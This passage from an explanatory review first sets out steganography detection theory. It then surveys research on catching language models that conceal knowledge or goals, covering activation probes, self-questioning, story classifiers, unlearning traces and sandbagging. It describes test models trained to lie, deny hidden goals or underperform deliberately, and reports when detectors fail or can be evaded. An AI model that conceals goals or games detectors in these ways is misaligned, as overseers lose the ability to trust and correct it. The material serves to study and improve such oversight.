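If the relative entropy ε is 0.1 bits and the false-alarm rate f is 0.05, the share of hiders caught, t, can be at most about 0.17. The first worked example needed a trace check that caught more than 64% of hiders at the same false-alarm rate. The formula allows such a check only if the relative entropy is at least about 1.15 bits. Below that, hiding is worthwhile however good the inspector is.

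The bound holds even for an inspector who knows exactly what ordinary and altered material look like, so real inspectors will usually do worse. But it applies only to the material being examined. An infected computer's operating system may show the same list of files as a clean one, in which case the relative entropy is zero and no analysis of that list can help. The list and the disk index together, however, are very different from those of a clean computer. An inspector who has reached the limit of one observation therefore needs another observation rather than a better analysis of the first.

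Perfect hiding is possible in theory. If the prisoners regularly sent each other random digits, an encrypted message could look exactly like another string of them, and the relative entropy would be zero. Bell and Whaley's penny among other pennies works for the same reason. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random digits. Most material that people send has patterns, and the hider has to reproduce them.

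### The square-root law

To reproduce those patterns perfectly, the hider must know exactly what ordinary material looks like. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) think it unlikely that anyone will ever manage this for something as complicated as digital photographs, because neither the hider nor the warden knows exactly what ordinary photographs look like. It is therefore useful to know how much someone can hide with an imperfect model of ordinary material.

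*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states that the amount a hider can safely hide grows only with the square root of the material available, which is known as a square-root law. With 100 times as much material, a hider can safely hide only 10 times as much.

Suppose, for example, that each pixel in a picture is black or white, independently of the others, and that in ordinary pictures half the pixels are white on average. The hider's model is slightly wrong, so the pixels that carry the message are white 60% of the time. An inspector who counts the white pixels in an ordinary picture of 10,000 pixels will find about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the hider uses 1,000 pixels, the average count rises by 100, or two standard deviations.

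A picture with 100 times as many pixels has 100 times as many white ones, but the standard deviation of the count is only 10 times as large. The hider must therefore use a smaller share of the pixels to keep the shift at two standard deviations.

| Pixels in the picture | Standard deviation of the white count | Pixels used for a shift of two standard deviations | Share of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
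| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Relative entropy shows that the same result holds for any test the inspector might use, not just a count. When the share of altered pixels is small, the relative entropy of each pixel is roughly proportional to the square of that share. If the share falls to a tenth of its previous value, each pixel contributes a hundredth as much, so it takes 100 times as many pixels to reach the same total. The total is about 2.9 bits in every row of the table.

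Ker's theorem describes what happens as a picture grows without limit. If the hidden amount grows faster than the square root of the number of pixels, some test will eventually detect it with as few errors as the inspector likes. If it grows more slowly, every test eventually becomes little better than guessing. Ker, Filler and Fridrich extended the proof to pictures in which each pixel depends on the one before. Experiments with the detectors of the time showed the same pattern.

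More data therefore helps an inspector against someone who keeps hiding at the same rate. If the hider still uses 10% of the pixels in a picture of 1,000,000 pixels, the count shifts by 20 standard deviations, which any inspector who counts would notice. The same applies to a series of photographs. If each altered photograph has a relative entropy of 0.1 bits and the photographs are independent, Cachin's lower limit on the miss rate falls from 93% for one photograph to 50% for ten and about 0.1% for 100. With a small fixed false-alarm rate, the best possible test's miss rate falls at essentially this exponential rate as photographs accumulate. More data helped the digit tests on company payments in the same way.

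An inspector who looks for a slight tendency across 100 photographs learns much more than one who judges each photograph separately and clears it because it looks ordinary. Ker noted in 2010 that nobody yet had a good general way to combine the evidence when the hider can choose how to spread the message across the photographs.

More data can also help the hider. If the hidden message needs only 1,000 pixels, moving it from the 10,000-pixel picture to the 1,000,000-pixel one reduces the shift from two standard deviations to a fifth of one. Likewise, a single forged invoice is harder to detect in a large company's accounts than in a small one's. Extra data helps an inspector only if the hider has to alter some of it too.

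The square-root law does not hold in every model. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cites other theoretical work in which the amount that can be hidden grows in proportion to the amount of material it is hidden in. The disagreement is largely about which kinds of hiding are realistic. A hider who knows the baseline exactly can exceed the law's limit, because the hiding leaves no small errors for the inspector to add up.

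### When hiding has to leave a trace

Taken literally, Whaley's rule is false, because a hider who matches the baseline exactly leaves no clue. But several circumstances can make a trace unavoidable.

Physics can make a trace unavoidable. Anything thick enough to absorb a strong source's radiation will also absorb X-rays, and a smuggler can avoid this only by using less shielding or staying away from the scanner. A trace is also unavoidable when an accurate record exists somewhere the hider cannot change it, as with the disk index or the genuine supplier's books in the accounting example. The false record will then disagree with the true one, though the inspector still has to compare them. Someone who has to keep hiding things at a steady rate, with an imperfect idea of what is normal, will also eventually make enough small errors for an inspector to detect.

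None of these applies to someone who hides a small amount once, or who hides something by leaving it out of records the inspector can't check. They also don't apply when the hider controls everything the inspector can observe. For example, a malicious program that can alter both the list of files and the reading of the disk can make the two agree.

Even when the evidence exists, finding it may take more computing power than anyone has. Cachin's bound limits even an inspector with unlimited computing time, whereas modern encryption works because real opponents don't have that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, people can alter machine-learning models in ways that no practical inspection would detect. Language models that conceal something in practice may still leave measurable traces, because they need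 not have been built with that much care.

An inspector who finds no trace should therefore ask whether the hiding would have had to leave one. Heavy shielding around a radioactive source shows up on a sufficiently powerful X-ray scanner, so a scan that shows no dense object is good evidence that no heavily shielded source is present. A normal-looking list of files doesn't help rule out a program that edits the list, since the program can remove its own entry.

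## Does concealment show inside a language model?

An interviewer cannot observe a suspect's thoughts, but anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while it answers a question. If hiding something takes extra work, some of those numbers should reflect it. Identifying them is hard because a large model computes millions of unlabeled numbers for a single sentence.

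### Probes and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. At every layer it computes several thousand activations for the token. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

The h's are the activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples labelled as lies or honest statements.

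The inspector then decides how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more lies but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. It can be trained without examples labelled as lies. People can then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents, such as legal language or flattery. The guess may be wrong, and a feature that tends to be active during lies may play no part in producing them.

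### What a model needs in order to hide something

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The model used the feminine form of the verb when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, but said it had no information about gender when a user asked directly.

To conceal a fact, a model seems to need the fact itself, a way to recognise questions about it, and a false account to give instead. If it also adjusts its denials to suit a suspicious questioner, it needs some representation of what the questioner knows. A model with a passive defect, such as a wrong date for a battle, needs only the wrong date. On this argument, concealment gives an inspector who can read activations more to find.

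However, finding the user's supposed gender represented inside the model is poor evidence of concealment. The model needs that information to choose the French verb, and would represent it the same way if it admitted the assumption when asked. Concealment adds only the false account and any tracking of the questioner.

Deception may leave no distinctive trace inside a model. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that answers every question by looking up a stored reply. Some of the replies are lies, but the program stores them in the same way as the honest ones. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another. The program may find each attack by searching through possible moves, without any internal marker for the idea of a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues expect cases of simple, reflex-like deception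 to work through separate mechanisms with no signal in common.

A model may also omit something without hiding it, because it is unable to report it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed models multiple-choice questions with a star beside the right answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it from the subject matter, without mentioning the star. The computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the fact that the star had decided the answer, so what looks like a lie about the model's reasons may not be one.

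A trained habit of leaving something out requires even less extra machinery, because the model never has to produce a false account. The argument that concealment needs such machinery is therefore stronger for a model that must improvise, answering unexpected questions consistently and adapting to whoever is asking, than for one that has learned a stock denial from a few thousand examples. Many experiments study stock denials of this kind.

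### Probes that catch instructed lies

Much of the research builds on a probe published in 2025 by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Apollo researchers trained the probe by giving the model the opening of a factual sentence after an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The sentence was the same in both cases, so the probe had to learn what the instruction changed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers then tested the probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

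In the headline result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a mistake in the released code. It set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens in honest responses, although the method called for one average score per response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in a role-playing test. That rate is still useful, because in the first worked example a trace check with 1% false alarms has to catch about 63% of hiders before hiding backfires.

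The method did not transfer well to other models. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It got an AUROC of 0.70 on the role-playing test, compared with the 0.96 the Apollo researchers had reported for Llama. Reading only the last token raised the score to 0.82. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a probe trained on role-play lies in a smaller Llama model scored 0.71 and 0.87 on two insider-trading tests but only 0.61 on deliberate underperformance.

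A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 57% of cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, and 19% when it allowed 1%. A few honest cases with very high scores are enough to cause this, because the threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all honest cases.

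The same experiment raises doubts about what such probes detect. A Gemini model had produced the deceptive behaviour, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. The probe must therefore have been responding to something in the transcripts rather than to the internal state of the model that deceived.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in detecting concealment. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), their features failed to detect strategic lies in a game but did separate responses to insider-trading prompts. The paper grouped those responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but did not make it, or refused. The features may therefore have reflected what the model did rather than whether it hid anything.

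### Lies that nobody asked for

An instruction to lie is part of the model's input, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares instructed deception with deception that arose without an instruction. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception but between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous deception.

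Tests on models trained to lie have also been discouraging. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues of instructed and trained lies, found detection accuracy close to chance in many settings. But Cooney and colleagues argue that such results are hard to interpret, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without representing it as false. They surveyed seven families of test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

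They therefore built 13 test models and looked for signs of the hidden belief elsewhere. For example, the later of the two models trained to assume a user's gender used that assumption in 78% of new situations where gender was relevant but nobody asked about it. Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors on instructed lies and on these trained ones. The Apollo probe read the model's answer. A second probe read the activations when the model replied to the question "did you lie in the last message?". The third detector used no activations, only how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was another language model, which read the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The table covers the other three, which did not read this reasoning.

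| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. At 0.65, the share of lies caught is 30 percentage points higher than the share of honest answers flagged. In the worked example, the gap had to be about 59 points when the false-alarm rate was 5%.

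The language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This was partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The AUROC fell less than the balanced accuracy, so the Apollo probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, but the threshold, which came from ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two well. An inspector would have trouble correcting the threshold without known lies from the suspect model.

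Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the probes did poorly because of the training or because denying knowledge of someone's gender is an unusual kind of lie. They gave a model without that training written instructions to behave the same way. The Apollo probe again did no better than chance, so it was unsuited to this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training had weakened the signal it relied on.

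Hopkins and colleagues tried to solve the problem with more varied examples. They collected 12 kinds of lies and trained models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on familiar kinds but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Detectors carried over best between similar situations, such as two in which a model claimed to be unable to do something, so they had probably learned the usual form of each lie. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

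These failures are easier to understand if deception has no single signal. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the models it examined, probes could use from 20 to nearly 100 separate directions in the activations to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Many of these directions may carry the same information, but they still give a probe many ways to rely on something that is absent from other kinds of lie.

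### Asking the model instead

Asking a model simple questions has often worked as well as reading its activations. Wang and colleagues compared methods on five kinds of dishonesty in Claude models, some of them further trained to lie. Asking a model whether a transcript of its own answers contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which first trained the model to be more honest in general, reached 0.88. Probes of the models' activations did poorly in early tests, and the team stopped pursuing them.

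In the one exception, Claude models answered multiple-choice questions correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. The researchers found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that marked the correct option, and a detector built on it identified the false answers perfectly. As in Dingeto's study, the evidence of concealment was a mismatch between what the model represented as correct and what it answered.

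In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, then gave another model various tools for guessing the fact. In every setting, the most effective tools supplied the first few words of a reply and had the trained model continue. A model that has learned to deny something when asked may reveal it when its reply has already begun in a different way. These tools did not require access to the model's activations.

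### The same denial, true from one model and false from another

More recent probes have done much better on trained lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contain a false statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Their most complex probe is a small network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange.

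The researchers tested the probe on eight models with hidden goals, including seven of the kinds that Cooney and colleagues had built. Each model lied by denying its own goal and truthfully denied goals it did not have. The researchers then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, with a maximum of 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models that hid an assumption about the user's gender. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, so the words alone could not show which denial was false. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

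This is the best evidence so far that concealment can show inside a model, but the probe may not have been necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting or denying a lie when asked whether it had been truthful. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The hidden goals therefore affected the models' answers. The test also left out many ambiguous cases, because it included only lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning and honest denials that the same monitor had passed.

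The lowest score on this test, an AUROC of 0.63, was for a model that deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English and denied doing so. When the conversation included an example of this behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal until it saw the example. If so, its earlier denial was the kind of learned response Smith and colleagues described, and the probe had little to detect.

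Another of the models steered customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a 2% false alarm rate. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers, no more than chance. An auditor who posed only as a free customer would have found nothing, because the goal was inactive for those customers.

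Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the probes to monitor models doing computer work, some of which had instructions to carry out a secret side task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a monitor that read the transcript. But the test compared steps taken after the side task began with ordinary steps, so the probe may have detected the forbidden work as much as the attempt to hide it.

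One of their tests used concealment that was not created for the experiment. Models from Chinese developers often give false answers about politically sensitive topics but sometimes answer truthfully. The probes distinguished the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that another model had rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, so borderline cases would probably lower the score.

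### Features that appeared after concealment training

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can pick up whatever happens to separate them. In two small studies, an independent researcher started instead from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researcher examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

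This test model first read documents about the flaws, then practised exploiting them, and was finally trained not to confess under questioning. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one hiding the objective and the other confessing it. In the fully trained model, 43 features were reliably more active on the responses that hid the objective.

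Two of these features seemed related to deflection. One was active when a response praised the question before avoiding it, and the other when a response used stock phrases about being an AI model. The table gives the difference in average activation between concealing and confessing responses at each stage.

| Stage | Praise before avoiding the question | Stock phrases about being an AI |
|---|---|---|
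| Original Llama model | 0.0200 | 0.0015 |
| After reading about the flaws | −0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| After learning to exploit them | −0.0046 | 0.0001 |
| After concealment training | 0.0398 | 0.0122 |

Hoffend's conclusion that the deflection features emerged only after concealment training holds if the comparison covers only the three stages of training. But the praise feature already showed half its final difference in the original model, before anyone had given the model anything to hide. Concealment training seems to have restored and strengthened an existing response to this kind of wording. The conclusion is better supported for the stock-phrase feature, whose difference was about eight times as large at the end as in the original model.

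At every stage, the model processed responses that had already been written. The features could therefore be reacting to polite evasions as a type of text, rather than to the model hiding something at that moment. The responses also appear to come from the concealment training data, so the features may mark text that the model had learned to produce. Adding the earlier part of the conversation made the differences disappear.

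It is also unclear how much this model knew about its own objective. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama model 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, and it falsely confessed in answer to four, including one about whether it had a hidden objective. If a model's reports about itself are this unreliable, it may not be concealing anything it knows when it denies something.

Hoffend also looked for signs that the test model treated its evaluators differently. The requests mentioned a preference, such as for bullet points, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers. The model followed the preference 80% of the time for reward models and peer reviewers, and 78% for readers. These results don't support the idea that the model keeps track of who is judging it. However, the test measured only whether the model did as asked, and the model had no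 reason to hide anything.

### Marks left by the training itself

Researchers usually study concealment by training a model to conceal something and comparing it with one that has not had this training. Any difference they find could be an effect of extra training in general rather than of concealment.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how serious this problem is. They studied 33 models that had undergone further training on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, six had learned to give bad advice, and one had learned to express a love of cats. Only the remaining six had learned to conceal something, a word that they would hint at but not say.

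The researchers gave each model and its original version the same random web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They looked only at the first five tokens, which were unrelated to the training. When they converted the differences into words, the model trained on cake recipes produced words such as "culinary". When they added the differences to a model's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling its training material.

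An AI investigator that saw these results and could ask the model five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. These marks would be very useful to an inspector who wants to know what a model was trained to do. But the cake model had them without hiding anything, so they are not evidence of concealment.

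Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can improve by always leaning towards that subject. Mixing in unrelated text largely removed the marks, though the models sometimes learned the intended facts less well. With equal amounts of both, the investigator usually could not identify more than the general subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace. An inspector who learned to recognise concealment from narrowly trained test models might therefore find nothing in a commercial model that had learned an unwanted behaviour during broad training.

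Results on trained concealment may differ so widely because some classifiers rely on marks left by the training. This may be true of the classifiers in *Seamless Deception*, which did much better on trained concealment than on instructed concealment. Cooney and colleagues compared lies and honest answers from the same trained model, so both carried the same marks of training, and the probes did far worse.

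The Bird Labs model provides a partial check on the newer probes. Its weights were the same whether its instructions mentioned a business customer or a free one, so any permanent mark of its training was present in both cases. The probe flagged the model only when the hidden goal was active, which is good evidence that the probe was not simply detecting narrow training. It could still have been detecting the active goal more than the denial. To separate these, researchers could train another model in the same way, on the same goal, but have it admit the goal when asked. A mark that appeared only in the model that denied the goal would be a much more convincing trace of concealment.

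### How far to trust an alarm

*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training a model against a lie detector can make the model more honest but can also teach it to evade the detector. A detector that works today may therefore become less reliable if developers train against it.

How reliable a detector needs to be depends on how inspectors use it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish using a detector as one of several auditing tools from using it to support claims such as "there is a 95% chance that this model has no hidden goal". They think the first use is plausible and the second is far beyond current methods. The later results from Hollinsworth and colleagues make the first use more plausible but support the second less, because a probe that finds nothing cannot rule out a goal that is inactive during the test.

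In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic were similarly cautious about searching large numbers of ordinary conversations for lies. Most of their detectors, which worked by questioning the model, flagged around 5% of Claude's replies to everyday requests. At that rate, a service that produced a million replies a day would have 50,000 to check, though some of the replies flagged in the study did contain mistakes. The researchers thought many of the detectors might be borderline useful for this purpose. They also noted that probes had already helped in audits of Anthropic's most advanced models, and suggested that honesty may be harder to read from activations than other properties that matter for safety.

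## Does concealment show in what a language model writes?

Most users of a commercial language model, and often outside inspectors too, see only what it writes, because the company that runs it does not share the activations. But inspectors can return the model to an earlier point in the conversation and ask it something else, which an interviewer can't do with a suspect.

### Questions after a lie

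In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under ordinary conditions.

After a model instructed to lie had made a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London, the researchers asked it 48 yes-or-no questions from a fixed list. Before each new question, they returned the model to the moment just after the lie. None of the questions were about the subject of the lie. Half were about lying in general, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", ten were factual, and 14 had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A formula like the one in a probe then weighted the answers and combined them into a probability that the model had lied.

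The formula learned its weights from about 1,800 lies and honest answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new subjects, and at least 0.94 on four versions of the older GPT-3 that had learned to lie through further training. It fell to 0.76 in role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog. When a model went along with a user's mistaken guess, the score was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. (Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had just lied did not work at all, because it never admitted it.)

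The detector seems to pick up the model's readiness to lie again. Its score closely followed the chance that the model's next answer would be a lie. An instruction to lie could trigger the detector before the model had said anything false, and the detector could miss a lie if the model had been told to be truthful from then on.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, and the detector still rated a lie as unlikely. This test comes close to comparing concealment with passive defects, which most studies don't do. However, the researchers planted these mistakes, and a model that was really ignorant might answer the 48 questions differently.

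The method therefore works only in a conversation where the model has lied or is about to lie. An inspector who doesn't know what a model is hiding may never ask about it, in which case there is no lie to follow up.

### Stories about something else

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May looked for a trace that inspectors could find without asking the right question. They tested whether a model that hides what it knows about a subject such as athletes also writes differently when asked for a short story.

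The researchers made two kinds of concealer from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For a prompted concealer, they instructed the model to refuse questions about athletes, or change the subject, unless the user gave a password. For a trained concealer, they trained the model further on three equal sets of examples. In the first, the model usually had to claim ignorance when asked about athletes. In the second, the same questions came with a password and the model had to answer correctly. The third contained ordinary requests, such as tips for staying healthy, so that the model would remain a useful chatbot. The other hidden topics were politicians, cities, wars and philosophy.

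The researchers then collected stories from the concealers and from the original models, which they counted as honest, and trained a small language model to tell the two sets of stories apart. Half of the test stories came from honest models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the idealized setting, the classifier learned from stories by the same model it was later tested on. This is easier than a real inspection, because an inspector rarely has labelled examples from the model being inspected. In the realistic setting, the classifier learned only from stories by other models that were hiding other topics.

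| Who judged the stories | Trained concealers | Prompted concealers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, idealized setting | Over 96% correct | At most 73% correct |
| Classifier, realistic setting | Over 95% correct | Failed in most cases |
| Human judges | 70% correct | 64% correct |

The human judges were ten computer science students who studied labelled examples and then judged ten stories of each kind. With only 100 judgments per column, the gap between 70% and 64% could easily be due to chance. The students also hardly agreed on which stories by the prompted concealer looked suspicious. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.03 for the prompted concealer's stories and 0.22 for the trained concealer's.

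Ashok and colleagues suggest that an inspector collect many stories and go by the majority verdict. Their overall accuracy for prompted concealers was 63%. If each verdict were independently right 63% of the time, the majority verdict from 101 stories would be right more than 99% of the time.

But this works only if the classifier is about equally accurate on honest and concealing models. It would also be 63% accurate if it flagged 80% of the concealing models' stories and 54% of the honest models' stories, but a majority vote would then label both kinds of model as concealing. To avoid this, the inspector needs a baseline for the suspect model when it is honest, which isn't available in the realistic setting.

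### Concealment or clumsy training?

Ashok and colleagues think the trained concealers were easy to spot because the training damaged their writing. The trained concealers' stories had a higher average perplexity than the prompted concealers' stories (5.57 compared with 4.01), which means their wording was harder for a language model to predict. They also contained fewer different three-word sequences (228 on average compared with 314), which the researchers took as a sign of repetition.

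This is probably only part of the reason. The counts of three-word sequences varied so much between stories that the best rule based on them alone would tell the two kinds of concealer apart only about 65% of the time, if the counts followed bell curves. The classifier was 98% accurate at telling trained concealers from honest models, so it must have used something else as well. A shorter story also has fewer different sequences, so the trained concealers may have written less without repeating themselves more.

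The ordinary requests in the training data may also have helped the classifier tell the two groups apart. Every model trained to conceal a topic had also been trained on the same public set of model answers, whatever the topic, while the honest models had no further training. The classifier could have learned to recognise the style of those answers, which would let it work on new models and new topics, as it did, without detecting concealment.

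Research on unlearning (training a model to forget something) supports this suspicion. A model that has really forgotten a subject has nothing left to hide, so its defect is passive. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained four models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then tested whether a classifier could tell the retrained models' writing from the originals'.

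One of their two methods, NPO, pushes the model away from its old answers and damaged its writing even on other subjects. The classifier recognised these models 99–100% of the time. The other method, RMU, scrambles the activations that the forbidden subject produces and changes the writing less. For that method, the classifier's accuracy depended on the model and the question:

| Model after RMU | Questions on the forgotten subject | Unrelated exam questions |
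|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 91% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 95% | 77% |
| Yi, 34 billion | 94% | 96% |

The Yi result suggests that a classifier can detect an altered model even when its prose isn't damaged. On unrelated questions, the answers of the altered and original Yi models had almost the same spread of perplexity, but the classifier told them apart 96% of the time. Further training can evidently change a model's writing in ways that ordinary measures of fluency miss. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that further training also leaves traces in the activations, whatever the training data contain.

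These models may not have completely forgotten, because other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little more training. But nobody had trained them to reveal it in return for a password, and they were still about as recognisable as the trained concealers when the method was NPO. The most likely explanation for the figures above 95% is therefore that the classifiers were detecting further training.

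Ashok and colleagues did not test this. They could train a third group of models on the same ordinary requests, but replace the refusals with open answers to questions about athletes. They could also make a fourth group forget athletes altogether. If the classifier flagged these groups as often as the concealers, t would equal f in the earlier condition and the trace would not help inspectors. The classifier would then raise many false alarms, because almost every commercial chatbot has had further training of some kind.

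The models prompted to conceal are better evidence of a trace, because their weights never changed and their writing stayed fluent. Ashok and colleagues argue that the classifier could not have detected these models by poor writing alone. That seems right, but the honest models were given no comparable instruction. Telling a small model to avoid a harmless subject, with no password or secret involved, might change its stories just as much.

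### Larger models

Even this weaker trace disappeared in larger models. The researchers tried the idealized setting on prompted versions of Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the classifier did no better than chance on any of them. They describe this as a failure above 70 billion parameters, though OpenAI has not published the sizes of its three models. They also tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Prompted concealment became harder to detect as model size increased, but trained concealment was easy to detect at all six sizes.

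The classifiers gave every story from the largest models the same label. The stories may have contained no trace of concealment, or the classifiers may have failed to learn. Using versions with up to 70 billion parameters made no difference, which makes the first explanation more likely. But all of these classifiers had the same basic design and judged stories. Another kind of writing, or a method that compared many stories at once, might still reveal traces.

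Ashok and colleagues do not explain the effect of size, beyond guessing that better concealment emerges as models grow. A simple explanation is that larger models follow instructions more precisely. An order to keep quiet about athletes has no bearing on a story about a haunted lighthouse, so a model that applied the order perfectly would write the same story with or without it. The relative entropy between honest and concealing stories would then be zero, and by Cachin's bound no classifier could beat chance, however many stories it was given. On this view, the small models left traces because they applied the instruction where it did not belong.

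This would also explain why other studies found lies easier to detect in larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on instructed lies by 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to work better on the more capable models. When Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters separated its own lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while small models were close to chance. In both studies, the model had been asked about the thing it was lying about. A capable model may leave clear evidence in its answers on that subject but none in anything else it writes.

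Unlearning showed the opposite pattern with model size from prompted concealment. The largest model in the table was the easiest to recognise as having undergone unlearning from its answers to unrelated questions. That comparison involved only four models from different developers, so size may not have been the reason.

Ashok and colleagues also tried the 48 yes-or-no questions on models that had not yet lied. The detector wrongly flagged the honest version of Llama 3 70B. One false alarm is weak evidence of how often the method would fail, but the earlier study had already given a reason to expect failures, which is that the questions have nothing to detect in a model that is not about to lie.

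### Failing a test on purpose

A model can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Here the inspector already knows which subject to ask about and has to decide whether the poor answers reflect a real lack of ability.

The clearest evidence of concealment is a change in performance when nothing relevant to the task has changed. If a model scores far higher when a meaningless password precedes each question, it could have answered all along. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used passwords this way to confirm that its test models were underperforming and had not lost the ability. A real inspector doesn't have the password, so researchers have looked for other signs.

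Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing. One who gets only 30 out of 100 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them.

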